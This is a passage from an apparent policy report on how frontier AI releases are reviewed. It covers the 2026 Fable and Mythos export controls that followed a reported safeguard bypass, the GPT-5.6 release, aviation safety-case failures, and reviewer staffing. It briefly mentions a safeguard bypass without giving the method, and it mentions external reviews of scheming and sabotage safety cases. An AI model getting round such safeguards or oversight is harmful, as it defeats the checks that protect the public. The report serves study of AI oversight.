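Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but people outside the company also opposed the export controls. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* reports that Katie Moussouris, apparently the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, said it should never have led to export controls. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly because defenders were losing a useful tool.

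The government had good reasons to act. Anthropic had been saying for two months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so any hole in those safeguards deserved urgent attention. Officials were also reacting to more than Amazon's report. According to one official, the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had already pushed for export controls after the dispute over Mythos's users. A suspension of a day or two to compare Fable with older models would have been easy to defend, but the suspension lasted 19 days, and Anthropic says it had already made such a comparison by the evening of the order.

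A safety case would have helped here, because the two sides seem to have been arguing about different claims, and an agreed claim in writing would at least have let officials know what to test. If Anthropic's top-level claim had been that nobody could get past Fable's safeguards, Amazon's report would have refuted it. If the claim had been that Fable gives attackers no more help than models already on the market, the report would have refuted it only if those models could not do the same thing. Anthropic's public position was close to the second claim. When it released Fable, it had said that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it warned that recalling models over narrow findings like this one would essentially stop all new releases.

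#### How the models came back

An unnamed official told the Washington Post that the government wanted stronger protections on Fable and a full account of who had received Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless programming requests than before.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when the department imposed the controls.

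On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, in a letter seen by Reuters. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones. The promise about future models matters most, because Anthropic made it to a department that had just shut down its best product, whereas the executive order had only invited developers to cooperate.

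Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating would depend on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily someone could find the technique. Officials could have used such a scale on 12 June. But the companies would be writing the standard for judging their own failures, so a government that adopted it should have someone other than the companies do the scoring.

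### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In early June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get approval for new models and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI was waiting for government approval three weeks later.

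*Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati in The Information, was the first report of the request. According to The Decoder's account of that report, the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Altman told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, by Gold, cites a source who told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20.

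OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable order, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that after OpenAI shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned him against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Axios' source gave a milder account, in which Lutnick was making sure that the relevant agencies had looked at the model. In both accounts, OpenAI had to satisfy agencies beyond the ones it had been negotiating with. The executive order lists no agencies that must agree to a release.

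The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government about the partners' participation, which implies less government control than the customer-by-customer approval described in Altman's memo. Altman's public comments were closer to the memo. He wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers."

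On 8 July the administration cleared the model for wide release after further testing by CAISI, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The next day Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and others, but did not say what they were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

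This was not a bad way to release a powerful model. A few known partners used it first, government scientists tested it, the company made changes, and the public waited about two weeks. An official following the procedure for Heron might have done something similar. But nobody has described the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they made GPT-5.6 safer, and competitors don't know whether they will have to make the same changes.

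### The secret framework

By mid-July the government had taken over from Anthropic and OpenAI the choice of which companies and agencies got early access to new frontier models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. Less than three weeks earlier, Lutnick had publicly described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

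The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the most advanced products of US developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, it will not apply to most companies.

The framework's text was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last of these matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable before release. A ban on sharing would remove one of the few reviewers that are both able to test such a model and independent of the White House.

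The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how officials have used the framework since August. When a new model comes out on schedule, outsiders can't tell whether it passed the review, fell below the threshold, or never went to the government, though each would mean something different for public safety.

### Who did which job

In 2026, the roles of developer, reviewer and approving official were far from properly divided, though they came closest to it in testing.

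| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Not required. Anthropic described its safeguards publicly | Not required. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's abilities | Not required by the executive order |
| Independent reviewer | CAISI tested the safeguards | CAISI tested the model | Government agencies run a classified benchmark |
| Published criterion | No | No | No |
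| Named approver | The Commerce Secretary, in the end | Unclear | The NSA director decides which models are covered. Who clears a release is not public |

CAISI is independent of the developers, but it belongs to the department that imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic. If its scientists thought the original order was a mistake, they would have had to tell their own Secretary. They also published no opinion on either model, so the public knows their view of Fable only from Anthropic's summary. It is also unclear whether the office has enough staff for this work.

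Amazon did some of a reviewer's work when it found the bypass, and it was right to report it. But it was not a disinterested party, because it has invested in Anthropic and, Quartz reports, its cloud platform was one of the ways partners would get access to GPT-5.6. Under a proper procedure, an official who received a finding like this would send it to a reviewer with no stake in either company before acting on it or, in an emergency, within a few days of the suspension.

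The hardest question is who made the decisions. Bessent took Jassy's call, officials asked the President to authorise the controls, and Lutnick's department issued them. White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its release, and then Lutnick wanted more agencies to agree. Gold found that AI companies were confused about who was in charge. Because several officials were involved and no reasons were published, each official can plausibly say that someone else decided.

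### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, argues that the executive order created an involuntary licensing system while claiming to be voluntary. The Center for American Progress, whose politics are quite different, came to the same view in an article by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction" on the day Trump signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders instead treated the order as voluntary and complained that a voluntary scheme would do almost nothing to protect people.

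Before 12 June, a developer could release its model if officials did not object, and Anthropic did so. After that date, OpenAI waited for explicit approval before releasing GPT-5.6, even though no law required it to. It had just seen a competitor lose its best model in an afternoon. A company that will not release a model until the government agrees is in much the same position as an oil platform operator whose safety case the regulator has not yet accepted. The critics are therefore right about GPT-5.6. It is less certain that they are right about every frontier model since then, because that depends on how the government has used a framework that outsiders can't read.

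A licensing system would at least have given OpenAI a deadline, a list of requirements and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that, without such limits, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with one the president has invested in. It presents these cases as hypothetical and concedes that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute, which the June order lacked.

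Supporters of the arrangement argue, with good reason, that if a model can find flaws in the software that banks and power companies use, the government should know before criminals do. Having 30 days of early access gives it some time to start repairs. The executive order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. If a model were released without warning, these organisations would learn what it could do at the same time as everyone else.

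The argument for secrecy is weaker. A columnist at Semafor argues that early access may help the government develop offensive cyber capabilities as well as defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to classify the tests. The columnist also argues that there may be little to publish yet, because the science of testing these models is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. But that immaturity seems to be a reason for openness, because officials will make mistakes with the tests that outside experts can't correct unless they can see them.

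De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable and shows how the government could be more open without revealing its methods. For decades, the government has published simple thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish which AI models need a review and how long the review may take.

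An AI model has no equivalent of key length, and any public measure of its cyber abilities would be cruder than the classified benchmark. A threshold for training compute would be easy to publish, but it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Officials could still use it as a first screen, then use the classified benchmark to decide the cases it catches. Northgate would then know months ahead that Heron needed a review, instead of learning it from a phone call in the week of the launch.

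## Two approved designs that failed: Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

The American releases of 2026 went ahead without a required safety case or a reviewer's published opinion, but having both doesn't guarantee a sound decision. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod had a safety case, an independent adviser and a government team that accepted the result. In 2006 one exploded because of a hazard that the safety case had listed but nobody had dealt with. The Boeing 737 MAX went through a different kind of approval, in which the manufacturer shows that it has met detailed rules, and two of the planes crashed within five months.

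### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Fire and smoke warnings went off within 90 seconds, and about six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), the crew could do nothing because the fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no suppression system.

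Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the government's inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct hot enough to ignite it. Engineers had created the danger through three design decisions, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The safety case should have caught it. From September 2002 the Ministry of Defence required one for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. The ministry's Nimrod team did the third and accepted the complete safety case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The roles of author, adviser and approver were therefore all filled, but the team that approved the safety case had also written part of it.

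#### What the safety case contained

Several statements in the safety case were false. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* goes through them. The Military Aviation Authority, the ministry's aviation regulator, now gives this manual to people who write safety cases.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had no such system |
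| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some ducts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Anyone with the maintenance records could have corrected the last figure. If it was a rate for a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly nonstop to produce a leak every fortnight. But BAE Systems wrote its part of the safety case with little help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Very few of them at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

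BAE Systems also handed over its reports with 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the duct, was both open and unclassified. The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, accuses the company of deliberately not telling its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

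#### How three organisations signed it

QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important handover meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully either. It then had to deal with the hazards BAE Systems had left open, and classed H73 as "tolerable" on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. He later said the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

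Each organisation's involvement probably reassured the others. The ministry's team had a report from the manufacturer and a signature from an adviser, but the signature added no second check because it was based on the manufacturer's presentation. QinetiQ had not even established its own role. Clear terms of appointment would have settled that. An official can also require the reviewer to list every document it has read.

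Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption is hard to guard against, because a long record of safe use is real evidence. METR relied partly on such a record when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, but said so openly. However, a good record is better evidence about common failures than rare ones, and it becomes weaker evidence when people start using the system differently, as the RAF did when it flew its ageing Nimrods more heavily over Iraq and Afghanistan.

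The ministry's team was also under pressure to save money. Its parent organisation had to cut costs by 20% in about five years, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review. The team's leader told the inquiry of feeling "abandoned" by superiors. In 1998 an internal team warned that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

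#### After the review

BAE Systems accepted responsibility for its failings and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The government created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate the armed forces' aircraft independently. Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to write its safety cases itself, with help from the people who use the equipment, and to call them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the equipment was safe. His risk case was an improved safety case under a new name, unlike the rival document that Clymer and colleagues propose.

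The ministry kept the old name, and some of the old problems came back. The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, found that safety cases were all too often just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to a claim.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one sensor, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which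 the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

#### What the regulator delegated

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a manufacturer choose some of its own engineers to act for the agency. These engineers examine designs, witness tests and decide whether parts of the aircraft comply with the rules. The FAA handed over more of this work as the MAX project went on, and eventually handed over approval of MCAS.

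Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. But Boeing paid and managed these engineers while they were supposed to represent the public. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the House investigators called this "conflicted representation" and listed it among five main causes. Northgate would be in a similar position if it could choose three of its own engineers to review Heron for the government.

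#### What the regulator knew about MCAS

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing first described MCAS as acting only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

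Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. House investigators thought Boeing had a "culture of concealment" towards the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing dismissed or did not properly address concerns about MCAS from some people inside the company, according to AirInsight (2020).

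The most damaging omission concerned the pilots' reaction time. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House investigators found that four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. In a safety case, the assumption of a four-second response would have been a side claim, and the test result a defeater. An FAA engineer who had only Boeing's assessment could have checked every calculation in it without discovering the problem.

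Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had followed FAA rules. The House investigators replied that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the system of rules is "fundamentally flawed". They were probably right, although the rules would have worked better if Boeing had told the FAA what it knew.

The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

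#### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate the approval of critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

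The FAA must also approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and the law bars the manufacturer from interfering with their work. But the manufacturer still employs them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised how these employees were managed, which reduced but did not eliminate the opportunities for retaliation against them.

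Congress later relaxed part of the Act, which had given manufacturers two years before new airliners would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been reasonable, since pilots would otherwise have had to switch between different alerting systems in the same family of aircraft. It also suggests that legislators find it hard to keep a safety deadline when a large manufacturer is about to miss it.

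### Signs that a review is empty

Some of the warning signs in these two cases were visible well before the accidents, and most would be easy to ask about.

| Sign | Nimrod | 737 MAX | What an official could ask about Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assume safety at the outset | "Safe anyway" after 30 years | The twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967 | What test result would have stopped Northgate from releasing Heron? |
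| Someone closes a finding without evidence | The ministry's team called H73 tolerable | Boeing kept its four-second assumption despite the simulator test | What new test or design change closed this finding? |
| The reviewer has not seen the final version | QinetiQ had read none of BAE Systems' reports | Key FAA engineers did not know about the stronger MCAS | Which version did the reviewer read and test, and when? |
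| The signature is a formality | The team signed during a slide presentation | Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it | Can the person who signed explain the three biggest risks? |
| Users have had no say | Few aircrew or engineers knew about the safety case | The pilots' manual left out MCAS | What do engineers at the water utilities think? |

The Nimrod's problems were much easier to find than the MAX's. An official who spent an afternoon checking five hazards picked at random from BAE Systems' reports would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one still open (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>). A similar check would not have revealed Boeing's simulator test, because the test was not in the documents the FAA received. To find something like that, a reviewer needs access to the company's internal records, or employees who can speak to the regulator without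 risking their careers.

Auditors can miss all of these signs if they check only whether people followed the procedure. A witness at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Hindsight makes these signs look more decisive than they were. Many safe aircraft are variants of old ones, and many sound safety cases are probably approved on the basis of a slide presentation. An official who refused approval over any one sign would reject too many sound cases. A single sign is a reason to look more closely, and several together should be enough to send the case back.

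### Do safety cases invite their authors to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares how regulators decide that a system is safe enough. Her main objection to safety cases is that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. A regulator who reads the argument may then adopt their way of thinking instead of challenging it.

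The Nimrod fits this description well, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Defenders mostly concede that the bias exists but deny that it is unique to safety cases. In a February 2014 message to an engineers' mailing list, preserved in *NYTimes* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the company engineers who approve designs for the FAA "don't suffer from it in spades". Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors seem to treat those arguments alike.

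Five years later, the MAX suggested that the engineers Ladkin asked about may suffer from it too. This helps defenders of safety cases, because Boeing's staff found reasons to believe in their aircraft without writing one. But Leveson thinks regulators are more likely to accept an unsafe system when they judge a free-form argument than when they check specific precautions against a list, and one failed design under each regime can't settle that comparison.

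Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but they reject some of the other criticisms because they rest on false premises. One such premise is that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. Haddon-Cave, who saw the damage a bad safety case can do, still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017.

For frontier models, Leveson's objection is a good reason to have reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases, because regulators have no tested list of precautions to use instead. Regulators can require the precautions that are well understood, such as testing the version that the company will release, and still use safety cases for everything else.

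### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody knows how much safety cases help. Habli and colleagues find little empirical evidence of their benefits, though they note that the same is true of most other safety activities. The 1995 evaluation of Britain's offshore regime is weak evidence because it relied largely on the operators' own estimates of risk. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that researchers had rarely asked practitioners what they gained from the method.

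It is hard to tell whether safety cases reduce major accidents, because such accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one every five years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. Researchers who compared the 20 years before the change with the 20 years after would expect four accidents and then two. But there would be about a 27% chance that the number did not fall at all, and the researchers would then probably conclude that safety cases had failed. Even if the number did fall, new equipment or better training might be the cause.

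Famous failures don't show how well safety cases work either, because an accident that a safety case prevented leaves nothing to investigate. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and saved XV230. That is plausible, because the hazard was already on the list, but it is a judgement about only one aircraft.

Whether reviewers find faults would be easier to measure. A government could plant known errors, such as a test on the wrong version or a finding closed without evidence, in several AI safety cases and count how many each review team catches. It could give other teams the same test results without the structured argument, to see whether the argument helps or misleads reviewers. This would not show that safety cases prevent accidents, but officials could have the results within months.

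## The staff, time and money that review needs

Reviewing every new frontier model properly might take about 30 full-time reviewers a year, and many more if approvals expire quickly. The cost would be small for a government or a large AI company. It is harder to find people who can do the work and don't depend on the companies they review.

### How much work one review takes

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives what seems to be the only published labour figure for an outside review of an AI safety case. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months on a single round of review, a total of about four person-months.

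A trained team would probably have been faster. Some of the six had never worked on a safety case, and the team spent the early part of the project on background reading and learning the method. They also had to write their own description of the system and its hazards because DeepMind hadn't published one. But an official would want the reviewer to run tests, interview people and see confidential material. The team ran no tests, interviewed nobody and saw almost nothing confidential, so four person-months could also be too low.

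METR has published the dates of its reviews but not the hours they took. It received Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and sent back a draft review two weeks later. It received Anthropic's revised report on 3 March and finished its updated review the next day. The review has five authors. If all five had worked on nothing else for those three weeks, the two rounds together would have taken about 3.5 person-months, less than half of what two rounds would take at the DeepMind team's rate.

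It helped that METR had already spent ten weeks reviewing an earlier report of the same kind, had its own measurements of the model, and could ask Anthropic's staff questions. The second round was quick because METR mostly had to delete criticisms that Anthropic had dealt with. A second round would take longer if the developer answered a criticism by adding a new sub-claim, as Northgate did for the password email.

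Even an experienced reviewer can take a long time. METR's next review took two months, though it covered only one section of a risk report. METR may have been waiting for answers from the developer for some of that time, because a review also takes up the developer's time.

### A year of reviews

Suppose developers release 12 frontier models a year. Each model comes with four safety cases, one for each main risk in the EU's Code of Practice: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each case goes through two rounds, and each round takes four person-months:

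12 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 384 person-months

That is 32 people working full-time for a year. All four inputs are partly guesses, so each is worth changing separately.

| Change to the assumptions | Person-months a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 32 |
| The second round takes half a month per case | 216 | 18 |
| Reviewers also run tests, so each round takes six person-months | 576 | 48 |
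| The official also decides before internal deployment, using separate safety cases | 768 | 64 |
| Approvals last three months, and each renewal needs a full review | 1,536 | 128 |

These figures leave out managers, training and holidays. If reviewers spend ten months of the year on reviews, the basic estimate rises from 32 people to about 38.

Renewals make the largest difference to staffing. If approvals expire every three months, a full review each time would take too many staff. If reviewers checked only what had changed, and this took half a month per case, the total would be 456 person-months, or 38 people instead of 128. This reduction depends on developers keeping accurate records of their changes and on reviewers recognizing when a small change has large effects.

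If each reviewer costs $300,000 a year, including salary and overheads, 32 reviewers would cost $9.6 million a year. Estimates from Brundage and colleagues provide a rough check, though they stress that these are very uncertain. They think an audit in which auditors verify most of a safety case might cost $1 million or more, so 12 such audits might cost $12 million or more. But $12 million is only 0.24% of $5 billion, the annual revenue above which the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to retain a licensed verifier.

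### One release in 30 days

Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. On the basic assumptions, reviewing one model takes 32 person-months. If Northgate needed ten of the 30 days to answer the first-round findings, the government would have only 20 days for review and would need 48 reviewers, or 12 for each safety case. With a quick second round, it would still need 27 reviewers.

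Twelve people can't review a safety case 12 times as fast as one person, because each of them has to read it, they have to compare their findings, and some tests take days regardless of how many people are on the review. The order also doesn't provide for a review of a safety case, so the 30 days probably weren't meant to be enough for one.

Releases don't arrive at regular intervals either. If 12 releases fell at random over the year, at least one month would have three or more about 69% of the time. Under the basic assumptions, three reviews at once would need 144 people, many of whom would have nothing to review in a quiet month.

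Starting earlier would help much more than hiring for the busiest month. Spread over six months, the same 32 person-months would need only five or six people. They could settle the top-level claim, the description of the system and the list of hazards while Northgate was still training Heron. That would leave the last 30 days for test results on the finished model, which nobody can review in advance. Barrett and colleagues leave open when reviewers should become involved. A reviewer who has spent months helping to improve a safety case may start to feel responsible for it, so someone new should read the final version.

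### What the American, British and European bodies have

#### The United States

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At $300,000 a person, that would pay for 33 people, with nothing left for computing power. Reviewing a year's safety cases would therefore use almost the whole budget, and the office already has models to test.

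CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns held the job for only a few days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that the new director had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned about three months later. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has been acting director since then.

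The rest of the staff may have been under a stop-work order, unable even to communicate with other agencies, for much of the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and June. *What Should Be Done*, the June essay from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, passed on a report of this but gave no source. CAISI examined Fable's safeguards in June and tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release in July, so any such order must have had exceptions or ended by then.

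By October the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

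The move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, as its supporters think. But the White House was also deciding which models could be released, and reviewers who report to the people making that decision will find it harder to tell them they are wrong. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders won't know whether it objected.

Congress may at least provide more money. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. On the same assumption about costs, $100 million would pay for more than 300 people, enough for even the row of the table that requires the most staff, with plenty left for testing.

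#### Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October. If spent evenly over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%.

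The institute has evaluated more than 30 models since 2023, according to an article by a Google Public Policy Fellow at CEPA, a think tank. That is roughly ten a year, close to the 12 in the estimate. The institute published its evaluation of Mythos within a week. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

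This record is good, but most of it is testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick one chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Their results would be useful evidence in a safety case, but somebody else would still have to check the argument. Moving 32 people from testing to review could take as much as a third of the institute's technical staff, so Britain would probably have to hire reviewers even though it has the strongest team.

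Many of the institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google. Their experience gives the institute much of its skill, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because some of them may want to go back. The White House treated a similar background as a reason to remove Burns.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has the most direct need for reviewers, because companies that sign the Code of Practice have to send it their model reports. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. Thirty-two reviewers would be about a quarter of that number, but the staff included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes AI and supervises other parts of the AI Act. The Commission sought outside technical help that year in a tender worth about €9 million, but it still needs enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor has done poor work.

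#### Secrets and security clearances

Extra money can't immediately provide reviewers with security clearances. The American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified, so a reviewer without a clearance couldn't compare Northgate's results with the government's. Checks for the highest American clearances often take months. The government should therefore clear a pool of reviewers before it needs them, including some who work outside the agencies that run the benchmark.

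### Nuclear and medicines regulators

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has more than 600 staff and recovers most of its costs from the industry. It assessed a Chinese reactor design, the UK HPR1000, from January 2017 to February 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a new drug application within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months if the drug is a priority. In fiscal 2025 it charged about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data.

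If 12 AI developers each paid a fee of that size, the fees would raise about $52 million a year, five times the American centre's budget. Companies in other dangerous industries already pay such sums, so AI developers could not easily argue that they can't afford a similar fee.

The review times are much less useful as a model. A reactor may run for 60 years, and a patent protects a drug for many years. Developers, however, earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, as *What Should Be Done* points out, so a ten-month review would amount to a ban on many models. But nuclear and medicines regulators need that time partly because they examine so much evidence, and a 30-day review of an AI model will be shallower unless much of the work is done before it starts.

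### Finding and paying more reviewers

American drug regulation is the best evidence that fees can work. Congress introduced them in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and approval times for new drugs roughly halved over the following decade. But the fees came with deadlines for the FDA's reviews, and in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by charging the same fee whether it approves or refuses a model, and by letting the official extend a deadline for a stated reason.

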